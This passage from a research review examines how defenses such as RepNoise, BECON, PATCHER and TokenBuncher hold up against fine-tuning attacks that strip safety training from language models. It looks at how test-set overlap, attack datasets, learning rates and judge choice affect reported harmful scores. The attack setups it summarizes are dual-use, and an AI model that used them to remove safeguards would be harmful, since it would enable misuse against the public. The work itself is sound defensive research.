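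The training code made a large difference. The original code trained the model to predict every token in an example, including the question and the padding that brings short examples up to a common length. The new code used a standard, widely tested trainer and trained the model only on the answers. To generate the attacked model's answers, the original code always chose the most likely next word, while the new code sampled from several likely ones. This change is unlikely to explain the failure, since Rosati and colleagues had compared the two methods and found almost no difference.

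Chance also affected the scores. Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise with three random seeds, and its scores after the strongest attack were 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77. They describe the third seed as a success in the text, which contradicts their table. The dataset and the size of the attack were the same in all three runs, so something other than overlap moved the score across almost its whole range.

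The rebuilt attack may also have been harsher than the original for a reason unrelated to overlap. Qi, Wei and colleagues chose the most harmful answer to each repeated question with the same classifier that later scored the attacked models. A model that learned to imitate these answers would therefore tend to get a high score, because the classifier had already rated them highly. This selection is fair, since a real attacker would also pick the worst examples available, but it means that the new sets changed several things at once.

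The rebuild shows that RepNoise does not reliably protect against a well-implemented attack with new questions from its own dataset. It is still unknown how much the overlap contributed to the original scores.

### Separate questions in later tests

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that the Booster researchers used the same overlapping files as RepNoise. Booster is a defense that tries to reduce how much a training step on harmful data can achieve. The 2026 paper confirms the overlap from its own inspection but doesn't give a figure. It replaces the files with three separate sets: 4,972 defense examples filtered from the RepNoise data, and the 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions from Qi, Wei and colleagues.

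Its method, BECON, creates flat regions in the loss surface. In the open-weight setting, the paper compares BECON with RepNoise and TAR on Llama-2-7B. The harmful score here is the percentage of answers that the BeaverTails moderation model flags. After five passes through the attack data, RepNoise scored between 9.6% and 13.0% at the three lowest learning rates, but 54.5% at the next higher rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it scored 15.7% after 20 passes and 43.4% after 50.

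So RepNoise seems to have resisted the weaker of these attacks without any shared questions, which doesn't fit easily with the complete failure Qi, Wei and colleagues found. But the two experiments are hard to compare. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* used LoRA for its attacks, while Qi, Wei and colleagues used the original attack settings, and it ran each attack only once. It also gives no scores for an undefended model under these attacks. TAR scored 42.6% after five passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the attack could evidently produce a harmful model, but TAR may have weakened the model's refusals before the attack began. Qi, Wei and colleagues saw this in TAR's biology models, which answered more harmful requests than the original model.

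Evidence from the service setting is stronger because it includes a model with ordinary safety training and no special defense. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, tested a defense that works in two stages. Before the customer's job, the company trains the model so that small changes to its weights do little to improve its predictions of harmful answers. During the job, it gives each of the customer's examples a weight, so that the model learns less from those that look harmful. For a question *x* with answer *y*, the method computes

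$$
r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)},
\qquad
w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}
$$

where *π* is the probability that the model currently gives to an answer, *y*<sub>refusal</sub> is a stock refusal and *τ* controls how strongly the weights differ. The sum runs over the examples in the same training batch. If the model finds a refusal much likelier than the customer's answer, *r* is low and the example counts for little.

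Overlap would inflate this method's scores. If the company had already trained the model to refuse the exact question in the customer's file, the refusal would be especially likely, *r* would fall, and the method would pick out the harmful example more easily than it could with a new question.

Nguyen and colleagues report taking their harmful data from the work on Booster and from Qi, Wei and colleagues. This does not establish whether they used the old overlapping files for the defense and the attack, but their scores suggest that they did not. For Llama-2-7B, the four comparison methods have the same harmful scores to two decimal places in *Antibody* and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* on all three tasks the papers share. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the papers very probably used the same separate sets. They therefore count as one team's adoption of the new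 sets, not two independent ones.

The shared tasks are SST2, AGNEWS (sorting news articles by topic) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A fifth of the customer's examples were harmful. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that the moderation model flagged, across the 699 test questions.

| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 |
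| Vaccine | 44.16 | 39.73 | 23.60 |
| Lisa | 22.94 | 20.93 | 5.86 |
| Booster | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 |
| BECON | 11.16 | 13.59 | 3.72 |
| Antibody | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Several defenses clearly work here without shared questions. Booster cut the harmful score by more than half on every task, although its developers had originally tested it on the overlapping files. Vaccine, which trains the model to tolerate disturbances in its internal activations, left the model more harmful than ordinary safety training did on two of the three tasks. Lisa and Antibody have an advantage over the rest because they also change the customer's training run, which is impossible once the weights are public. Even Antibody was much less effective when the customer's task was to follow general instructions, with a harmful score of 24.18% against 39.48% for ordinary safety training.

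These results count against the idea that defenses appear to work only because they were built using the test questions. They don't measure how much a given defense loses without that overlap. Measuring that would require testing the same defense against the same attack on both versions of the data.

### Reworded questions and AdvBench

Removing identical questions still leaves those that ask for the same thing in other words. This is a particular concern for AdvBench, because a language model generated most of its instructions from the same 50 examples. If a researcher trains a defense on part of AdvBench and tests it on the rest, a search for identical text may find no overlap even though the defended model has been trained to refuse nearly the same requests.

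Testing on a different dataset doesn't entirely prevent overlap with the training data, because HEx-PHI shares source material with both AdvBench and BeaverTails. If a defense was trained on either, a HEx-PHI test may repeat some of the training questions, and a check for identical text would miss the ones that were rewritten for HEx-PHI.

A safer procedure is to group questions by what they ask for and then put each group, with all its wordings and answers, in a single set. Researchers would have to decide how similar two requests must be to belong in the same group. A strict rule keeps only close paraphrases together, while a loose one starts to put whole topics in a single set, which turns the experiment into a test of unseen kinds of harm.

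## What happens when the attacker trains on different harmful data

An attacker who never sees the defender's files will train on different data, which may or may not resemble the defense data. The RepNoise experiments from 2024 are still the fullest test of how much the resemblance matters. Rosati and colleagues built the defense on BeaverTails and attacked it with unseen BeaverTails pairs, kinds of harm left out of the defense data, HEx-PHI, and a different task. Newer defenses have done better than RepNoise in several comparisons but have been tested on a narrower range of attack data.

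### Where the defense data enters RepNoise

RepNoise trains the model to minimize a loss with three parts:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}
$$

The stability term is the model's error in predicting safe answers, and the noise term measures how far its activations on harmful text are from random noise. The ascent term is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, and training increases this error because the term has a minus sign. The weights α and β set the balance among the three terms.

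The method computes both harmful terms at every layer. It skips the words that a harmful example shares with its safe counterpart, mainly the words in the question, so the terms apply mostly to the harmful answers.

Both terms use only the defense data, so the defense can protect against training on other harmful text only if the model processes that text in much the same way as the defense data.

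### Withheld kinds of harm

Within BeaverTails, the protection held up well when the attacker used 5,000 pairs that the defender had not, although the two halves of the data may have shared questions. Rosati and colleagues then withheld five kinds of harm from the defense data and attacked with 1,000 pairs of the withheld kind. The table gives mean harmful scores at three learning rates, from lowest to highest.

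| Withheld from the defense | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.49, 0.76, 0.77 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 |
| Toxic | 0.40, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.53, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 |

RepNoise averages 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 across the five rows, compared with 0.08, 0.10 and 0.11 when the attacker used 1,000 of the defender's own pairs. Withholding the category therefore did not measurably weaken the defense.

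It is less certain that the withheld material was new to the model. Each label applies to a question-answer pair, so a second answer to the same question can have a different label and stay in the defense data. Rosati and colleagues call these attacks in-distribution because the withheld pairs come from the same source as the rest.

The zeros in the last row could come from models that no longer write fluent text, since the classifier would give nonsense a low score too. The paper doesn't flag these models as broken, but some models that score 0.00 elsewhere in the paper have lost fluency, and even the safety-trained model scores 0.05 before any attack.

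### The same task with HEx-PHI questions

The next attack kept the same task but used a different dataset, HEx-PHI. HEx-PHI has no answers, so Rosati and colleagues generated them. The original Llama-2-7b-chat produced refusals, and a copy they had already made harmful with BeaverTails produced harmful answers. They checked both sets by hand, then trained the defended model on 100 of the harmful pairs. Its score reached 0.74, about the same as the undefended model's after training on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs. After the same attack with 100 BeaverTails pairs, the defended model scored 0.06.

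Rosati and colleagues call the shift slight, since the questions differ mainly in source, format and a few categories. The harmful answers may have been even closer to the defense data, since they came from a model that had learned to comply by training on BeaverTails. The defense had coped with missing topics, but it failed on questions from a different source even though most of their topics were familiar.

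We can't tell from the gap between 0.74 and 0.06 how much of RepNoise's failure came from the change of data, because neither score is reported alongside one for the undefended model. In what seems to be the same attack with 100 BeaverTails pairs, the undefended model also reached only 0.06. If it is the same attack, it was too weak to test the defense, and RepNoise's low score against it isn't evidence that the defense works. RepNoise clearly failed against the HEx-PHI attack, but that attack may have been stronger on any model, perhaps because someone had checked every harmful answer, while the BeaverTails labels are noisy.

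Rosati and colleagues then ran the defense on the other 230 HEx-PHI questions and repeated the attack with the separate 100. The score fell to 0.01. In their view, this confirms that RepNoise works when the defender has samples from the attacker's domain.

That is the most likely interpretation, but the new defense differed in its learning rate as well as its data. The rate was 15 times that of the BeaverTails defense, which makes damage to the model more likely. The paper doesn't report any check of this model's fluency or general abilities, or whether it still resisted training on BeaverTails.

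The attack was also small. On BeaverTails, a defense using 1,000 samples mostly failed against attacks with 1,000 pairs or more, so a defense using 230 samples might not hold against a larger HEx-PHI attack.

### From answering questions to continuing toxic text

In the test with the least similar datasets, Rosati and colleagues built defenses on BeaverTails and attacked them with data from the toxic-text task, and also did the reverse. Different judges score the two tasks, so only rows with the same attack data are comparable.

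| Defense data | Attack data | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Under the weakest toxic-text attack, the BeaverTails defense was worse than no defense, with a score of 0.63 compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. It helped only a little at the higher rates. A defender who relied on it would have made the weakest attack easier for someone with few resources.

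Protection was better in the other direction. A defense built on at most 351 toxic passages stopped the weakest BeaverTails attack and lowered the score by 0.30 at the middle rate. This could be because toxic text makes better defense data or because the settings differed. For toxic text, Rosati and colleagues used four training passes instead of one and a far larger β, so this defense pushed much harder against harmful text in general.

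### What a defender would have to cover

The advice to collect defense data from every domain is hard to follow without knowing what counts as a domain. The results on withheld categories suggest that a defender can leave out whole topics, while the HEx-PHI result suggests that covering most topics isn't enough. If both hold, a list of harm categories is the wrong guide to which data to collect, and the source or phrasing of the questions may matter more.

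Both findings may fail to hold, because all of these results come from a single random seed. The sample sizes are a smaller worry, since chance in the choice of 100 questions can't turn 0.06 into 0.74. Changing the seed can have an effect that large. Even against BeaverTails attacks, other seeds had moved RepNoise's score from about 0.1 to above 0.7.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a later replication, found a similar spread in two BeaverTails attacks that it reports with three seeds each. With RepNoise, 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9% of answers were harmful in one attack, and 9.6%, 46.2% and 42.2% in the other. Because results vary this much on familiar data, one run per distance gives only a rough estimate of how protection declines.

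### Safety data that resembles the attack data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that defenders should want data unlike the attacker's for ordinary safety training, whereas if coverage were the problem, they should want data as close to it as possible. They suspect that refusals learned from a narrow set of examples are easy to overwrite with similar examples.

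They started from Llama-2 models without safety training and taught them to follow instructions. For safety they used the 7,774 different questions of the smaller BeaverTails release, with answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. To choose among these examples, they measured how closely each one resembled the later training data *D*:

$$
s(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z' \in D} \cos\big(f(z), f(z')\big)
$$

Here *f(z)* is the model's internal activation at the last word of example *z*, and the cosine is highest when two activations point the same way. They trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar ones and a random selection. One of their attacks then used PureBad, the 100 harmful pairs from Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The BeaverTails moderation model checked the answers to HEx-PHI prompts, and the harmful score is the share of answers it flagged.

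| Model | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 76.67% | 76.33% | 76.33% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 80.67% | 78.33% | 76.33% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 89.33% | 84.00% | 77.67% |

The smaller model's results don't support the claim. With 5,000 examples the least similar data did slightly worse, and with 1,000 there was no difference. The larger model's results fit the claim better, especially in the last row, where the gap is nearly 12 points. But the larger models built on less similar data were already safer before the attack, averaging 24.67% against 30.00% with 1,000 examples, so part of the gap doesn't come from resisting the attack. Hsiung and colleagues found clearer differences after fine-tuning on harmless data.

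None of these choices kept a model safe. The 7B model reached 75.33% with no safety examples and still reached 64.00% with all 7,774.

The study is also consistent with the RepNoise results, because the two use different kinds of data. The study's safety data consists of safe answers, which ordinary training teaches the model to give, while RepNoise uses harmful answers and is designed to make them hard to learn. Similarity could therefore weaken the protection from ordinary safety training and still be necessary for the protection from RepNoise.

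Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep their safety data private, and this advice applies either way. Developers can't follow it if they build a defense on BeaverTails, because anyone can look up what the dataset covers and choose attack data accordingly.

### BECON against PureBad

BECON also learns from BeaverTails. To create its flat regions, the method takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and measures how much the harmful loss *L*<sub>H</sub> falls. For a short step,

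$$
L_{\text{H}}(\theta) - L_{\text{H}}(\theta_{\text{trial}}) \approx \rho\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{H}}(\theta) \rVert
$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and the right-hand side is ρ times the steepness of the loss. Training keeps this drop small, but only for the defense data.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tests this in the service setting. The customer's file had 1,000 examples, including 10% harmful ones from PureBad. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that the BeaverTails moderation model flagged.

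| Customer's task | Ordinary safety training | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 15.79 | 2.73 |
| AGNEWS | 14.50 | 2.96 |
| GSM8K | 11.30 | 2.48 |

Accuracy on the customer's task did not suffer, and on GSM8K it rose from 11.63% to 15.33%.

Undefended scores of 11% to 16% are low for a fine-tuning attack, but high enough to detect a benefit from a defense. For a GSM8K file with no harmful examples, the paper reports scores of 2.05% with ordinary safety training and 1.86% with BECON. Adding PureBad therefore raised the score by about nine points with ordinary safety training and by less than one with BECON. The final gap between the two models is about 60 answers across 699 test questions, far more than chance would produce.

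The change of dataset also made little difference. With BeaverTails as the attack data and the same share of harmful examples, the GSM8K scores were 15.59% without BECON and 2.20% with it. BECON prevented about 97% of the increase from BeaverTails and 93% of the increase from PureBad. This is much clearer evidence that protection can carry over to new data than the RepNoise result against HEx-PHI, because BECON was tested against two attacks of similar strength, with an undefended score for each.

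The test is also easy because the attack is mild. When the attacker trained only on BeaverTails pairs, as someone with the weights could, BECON's score rose to 27.5% after 20 passes and 50.2% after 50. There is little reason to expect BECON to withstand a long attack with unfamiliar data if it can't withstand one with familiar data, and the paper reports no such attack with PureBad. The paper also notes that protection may weaken when the harmful behavior is very different from the defense data. The PureBad comparison doesn't include Booster or any other special defense, so it can't show whether BECON's protection carries over to unfamiliar data better than theirs.

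The test prompts were the 699 questions from BeaverTails-Evaluation. The attack data, now drawn from another source, did not include them. But they came from the same project as the defense data, which had taught the model safe answers to similar questions.

### PATCHER and three attack datasets

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varies both the attack data and the test prompts. It introduces PATCHER, a defense that rehearses the attack. PATCHER first trains a copy of the model on harmful BeaverTails pairs for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

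$$
L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L(\theta + \delta,\, D_{\text{safe}}) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,\, D_{\text{safe}})
$$

*D*<sub>safe</sub> contains harmful questions with safe answers, and α is 0.5. The method reuses each δ for 1,000 training steps, which makes long rehearsals practical. It repeats this cycle 15 times.

A defense trained against a simulated attack can learn to resist that attack and little else. The theory behind PATCHER assumes that the simulated and real attacks use the same dataset, so it doesn't guarantee protection when the attacker uses different data.

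*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of overfitting in four other defenses, mostly for image models. For example, a defender who wants to stop a model from imitating a certain painter may be able to work with only some of the paintings, while the attacker can collect others. Li and colleagues changed the attacker's data, training method or starting weights, one at a time. Protection dropped substantially, and in many cases the defended model relearned the skill nearly as well as an unprotected one. This overall result doesn't separate the effect of new data from that of the other changes, but it shows how narrow protection can be even when the harmful skill stays the same.

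PATCHER's developers attacked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by training all of its weights on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 from GSM8K. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or Toxic-DPO, another public collection of harmful requests and answers. They then tested the model on 250 prompts from AdvBench, 200 from HEx-PHI and 250 from BeaverTails. A language model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful score is the percentage that received a 5, averaged over five seeds. Each cell gives the score for ordinary safety training and then for PATCHER.

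| Attack data | AdvBench prompts | HEx-PHI prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0, 18.2 | 58.6, 26.5 | 38.8, 18.1 | 30.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4, 37.1 | 66.6, 47.8 | 29.8, 18.8 | 21.0 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1, 71.4 | 71.1, 57.3 | 25.2, 15.7 | 9.3 |

PATCHER's advantage shrank by almost a third when the attacker trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though that dataset is closely related to BeaverTails, and by more than two thirds with Toxic-DPO. After the Toxic-DPO attack, its AdvBench score differed from that of ordinary safety training by no more than the variation between seeds. PATCHER usually kept some protection when the data changed, a better result than RepNoise had against HEx-PHI.

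Distance may not be the whole explanation, because the two unfamiliar datasets may make stronger attacks. On AdvBench and HEx-PHI prompts, the model with ordinary safety training also became more harmful after those attacks than after the BeaverTails one. PATCHER might have done worse against an equally strong attack built from BeaverTails.

Other defenses gave little protection to begin with. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine cells. Booster had cut harmful scores by more than half in the service tests, but here it gave no consistent benefit with any attack dataset. The service tests used LoRA, while this attack changed every weight.

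The harmless part of the attack file also mattered. When PATCHER's developers kept BeaverTails as the harmful source but replaced GSM8K with Alpaca, PATCHER averaged 42.8% across the three sets of prompts, against 48.8% for ordinary safety training. With Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, the scores were 36.2% and 48.7%. PATCHER's advantage fell from 30 points to 6 with Alpaca and 12.5 with Code-Alpaca, as large a loss as changing the harmful dataset caused. The developers suggest that general instructions resemble harmful question-answering more than school mathematics does. A defense may therefore look stronger when the customer's task in the test is mathematics than when it is everyday requests.

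These gaps depend heavily on the judge. The developers repeated the scoring for the BeaverTails attack with four other language models. PATCHER still had the lowest average with each of them, but its advantage over ordinary safety training was only 3 to 6 points instead of 30. A student who labeled 650 answers by hand disagreed with Qwen3-Max on about a fifth to a quarter of the answers it had judged harmful. The other four models were not used to score the Toxic-DPO attack, so it is unclear whether PATCHER would have any advantage there under their scoring.

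PATCHER scored 18.1%, 18.8% and 15.7% on BeaverTails prompts after the three attacks, so anyone testing only on those prompts would have concluded that the defended model was equally safe after each one. On AdvBench prompts, it scored 18.2%, 37.1% and 71.4% after the same attacks. BECON's PureBad test used only BeaverTails prompts, so its low scores can't rule out a similar rise on prompts from other sources.

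## What happens when only the test prompts change

The PATCHER scores also bear on the main argument for familiar prompts, that they show an attack's effect most clearly. After the BeaverTails attack, the model with ordinary safety training scored 17 to 20 points lower on BeaverTails prompts than on AdvBench or HEx-PHI prompts, perhaps because many BeaverTails prompts are too mild to earn the worst grade even when the model complies. Few published tests isolate the effect of the prompts this well. The model, attack and judge were the same each time, so the prompts must account for the difference.

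### TokenBuncher on HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Feng and colleagues also tested the same attacked models on two sets of questions. Their first defense against reinforcement learning failed to carry over to all of the attacker's questions, so they built a stronger one, TokenBuncher. It still trains the model to answer harmful questions predictably, but it also adds slight noise to the probabilities of unlikely words. An attack that pushes the model away from its refusals amplifies this noise, which tends to turn the answers into gibberish.

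The defense used 10,000 unsafe BeaverTails examples, and the attack used 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails questions. The test prompts were 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 313 requests from StrongREJECT that Feng and colleagues describe as more dangerous. One judge was BeaverDam-7B, a moderation model from the BeaverTails project, and the harmful score is the share of answers it marked unsafe. For most experiments, Feng and colleagues also report the mean grade given by Llama-3.1-70B, a general language model. This mean grade exceeds 9 for the most harmful models.

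The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after an attack with GRPO, one of four reinforcement learning algorithms in the study. CTRAP and SEAM are defenses designed to make a model's abilities collapse if someone trains it to be harmful.

| Defense | HarmBench, share harmful | StrongREJECT, share harmful | HarmBench, mean grade | StrongREJECT, mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before the attack | 7.75% | 5.75% | 4.20 | 1.45 |
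| None | 45.00% | 78.59% | 9.04 | 9.03 |
| RepNoise | 48.50% | 75.40% | 8.98 | 9.23 |
| CTRAP | 34.50% | 68.69% | 6.04 | 6.44 |
| Booster | 38.25% | 57.19% | 7.48 | 7.68 |
| SEAM | 42.50% | 71.88% | 8.50 | 9.32 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.75% | 0.32% | 0.59 | 0.32 |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT both detected the attack, although neither came from BeaverTails, the attack's dataset. The undefended model's harmful score rose by 37 points on HarmBench and 73 on StrongREJECT. With TokenBuncher, the score stayed below 2% on both sets for all three models and all four algorithms, so the defense's success doesn't depend on being tested with BeaverTails prompts.

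TokenBuncher's protection depends on the kind of attack and the data used in it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who first trains the model on harmful answers can still bring back harmful replies, though this weakens the model's general abilities. When they attacked with SORRY-Bench requests hidden in role-play and invented scenarios, TokenBuncher's score rose to 13.50% on HarmBench and 14.06% on StrongREJECT. They don't report the undefended model's score after that attack, so it is unclear how much the defense still helped.

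### Defenses that change places

The older defenses often ranked differently on the two test sets. BeaverDam compares RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM across three models and four algorithms, which gives twelve comparisons. In nine of them, the defense with the lowest score on HarmBench did not have the lowest score on StrongREJECT, and in three of those nine it had the highest.

The clearest case is Ministral-8B after an attack with REINFORCE++, another of the four algorithms. SEAM had the lowest score of the four defenses on HarmBench (42.25%) but the highest on StrongREJECT (80.51%). RepNoise had the highest on HarmBench (53.25%) and the lowest on StrongREJECT (71.25%). These gaps of 11 and 9 points are too large to be explained by the number of questions. A researcher would have recommended SEAM after using only HarmBench, but RepNoise after using only StrongREJECT.

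The order of the defenses changes much less between HarmBench and StrongREJECT when Llama-3.1-70B does the grading. The best of the four defenses on HarmBench is also the best on StrongREJECT in nine of the twelve comparisons, and for the attacked Ministral-8B, SEAM does better than RepNoise on both. This may be partly because the score is a mean grade instead of a share. Still, if two defenses change places under one judge but not another, the change is weak evidence that one of them suits a particular kind of question.

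The gap between the test sets also depends on the judge. After the GRPO attack, BeaverDam marked 45% of the undefended model's HarmBench answers and 79% of its StrongREJECT answers as harmful, while Llama's mean grades for the same two sets were 9.04 and 9.03. BeaverDam may miss harm when requests are unlike those in BeaverTails. Llama's grades may be too high on HarmBench, where they averaged 4.20 even before the attack, although BeaverDam marked under 8% of those earlier answers as harmful. Human labels on a sample of the answers could show which judge is more accurate.

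### RepNoise on three test sets

Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model defended with RepNoise on data with no harmful questions or answers, then tested it on BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful instructions in 45 categories. In one version, 100 harmless examples taught the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. The other version used 100 examples from Alpaca, selected by comparing a model's internal activations on different texts. They trained the model on the examples for 25 passes, which took more computation than the original attack with 1,000 BeaverTails pairs but less than the one with 10,000.

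They ran each experiment five times and show the scores in a bar chart without printed values. They conclude that training on harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. They argue that the defense had not removed harmful information from the model, because harmless examples could not have put it back. They used two test sets from outside BeaverTails, which makes it less likely that the result reflects only that dataset's questions.

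Rosati and colleagues had concluded the opposite from their own test, that RepNoise defends against both kinds of training. For training, they used 10 examples of the obedient assistant and, separately, all 52,002 Alpaca examples. GPT-4 graded the answers to harmful prompts from Qi, Zeng and colleagues on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the mean grade.

| Training data | Undefended model, before and after | RepNoise, before and after |
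|---|---|---|
| 10 examples of an obedient assistant | 1.02, 4.2 | 1.03, 3.4 |
| 52,002 Alpaca examples | 1.02, 1.68 | 1.16, 2.13 |

The results don't support such a strong claim. RepNoise prevented about a quarter of the rise in harmfulness from the first kind of training. After the second kind, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one, and its harmfulness had risen by more. Rosati and colleagues call it "slightly more susceptible" in that case, but still count the result as a successful defense because its final harmfulness score was low.

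The two teams' conclusions differ more than their results. The teams also tested different versions of the defense, so the difference in outcome can't be attributed to the test prompts. Rosati and colleagues set β, the weight on making harmful answers less likely, to 4 for this test, while Qi, Wei and colleagues used the released model, which has a β of 0.001.

In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on five harmless tasks that turn text into structured data, such as restaurant descriptions. They found no increase in harmfulness on BeaverTails prompts, with scores of 0.03 to 0.06 for the undefended model and 0.00 to 0.16 for RepNoise. The training tasks were also very different from general instructions, so this result does not show that BeaverTails prompts hide the damage that HEx-PHI reveals.

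### The format of the question

The format of a question can also change the score. In their earlier tests of RepNoise, Qi, Wei and colleagues asked the BeaverTails questions in a plain question-and-answer format. After the harmless training, they asked the same questions in the format of the training data. For the obedient assistant, this included the instruction to obey, so the scores measure the combined effect of the training and the instruction. Testing the undefended model in the same format keeps the comparison between the two models fair, but the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

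The effect is smaller for TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR's two released biology models, without attacking them first, on SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no defense | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| First TAR model | 58.3 | 29.9 |
| Second TAR model | 32.2 | 18.8 |

The models rank in the same order on both prompt sets, but the size of the side effect differs. The second TAR model gave about one and a half times as many harmful answers as the original on SORRY-Bench and more than four times as many on HEx-PHI. The damage might seem modest from the SORRY-Bench results alone.

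These figures also combine two formats. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each test with and without a special marker at the start of the text and reported the lower score. For the second TAR model, adding the marker lowered the SORRY-Bench score from 39.2% to 32.2% but raised the HEx-PHI score from 18.8% to 21.8%. The table therefore shows this model's SORRY-Bench score with the marker and its HEx-PHI score without it.

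### A new test set usually brings a new judge

In the three-set test of RepNoise, each set of questions had a different judge. Qi, Wei and colleagues used the classifier from the RepNoise work for BeaverTails and averaged its outputs. For HEx-PHI, they used GPT-4 and counted the answers with the worst grade. For SORRY-Bench, they used a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct fine-tuned for that benchmark, which labels each answer safe or unsafe. This is standard practice for each test set and makes the scores comparable with those in other papers that use the same set. But a difference between two bars for the same model can come from the questions, the judge or the type of score.

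Let *S(A, J)* be the harmful score of one attacked model on test set *A* with judge *J*. If a second set *B* comes with its own judge *K*, the difference between the published scores has two parts:

$$
S(A,J)-S(B,K)=\underbrace{S(A,J)-S(B,J)}_{\text{change of questions}}+\underbrace{S(B,J)-S(B,K)}_{\text{change of judge}}
$$

The middle term, *S(B, J)*, is the score the old judge would give to the answers on the new questions. Researchers can get it without more training, since they already have the answers. It is useful only if the old judge is accurate on the new questions, and BeaverDam's results on HarmBench give some reason to doubt that.

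The same concern applies to the RepNoise classifier. Rosati and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, a small language model suited to classification, on about 330,000 BeaverTails question-answer pairs with human safety labels. They followed Ji and colleagues, who had trained their own moderation model on the dataset. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that it missed no harmful answers and flagged no harmless ones.

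To check GPT-4o-mini against other judges, the researchers used them all to score three models' answers to the 300 BeaverTails questions from the main test. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the other judges gave scores between 0 and 1.

| Model | RepNoise classifier | GPT-4o-mini | Perspective API | OpenAI moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, before the attack | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
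| Undefended, after the attack | 0.73 | 4.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| RepNoise, after the attack | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

RepNoise lowers the harmful score by similar amounts under the first two judges, about 0.62 with GPT-4o-mini's grades converted to a 0-to-1 scale and 0.61 with the classifier. The Perspective API ranks the models differently, and its scores make the attacked RepNoise model appear safer than the original model before any attack. The API measures toxic language, so it misses most of what the attack did.

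The classifier and GPT-4o-mini had a rank correlation of 0.77, but their agreement on harder cases, such as vague or partial answers, could be much lower. Two of the three models mostly refused and one mostly complied, so any judge that could tell refusals from compliance would produce a fairly high correlation across all three. The comparison also used only BeaverTails questions.

Researchers have also used the same classifier for other purposes. Rosati and colleagues used it to confirm that the refusals in their defense data were safe. Qi, Wei and colleagues used it to choose the most harmful answers for their separate attack set. Feng and colleagues used it to supply the rewards in their reinforcement learning attacks, which trained models to write answers that a BeaverTails-trained classifier labels harmful. They then scored the results with BeaverDam, which was also trained on BeaverTails.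 This could exaggerate how harmful the attacked models became, so it is worth reporting results from a judge with different training, as Feng and colleagues did in most of their experiments.

### How well test sets agree

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison with *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing models whose weights are public. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that cost the model no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. This limit excludes attacks that leave a model willing to answer but too damaged to be useful.

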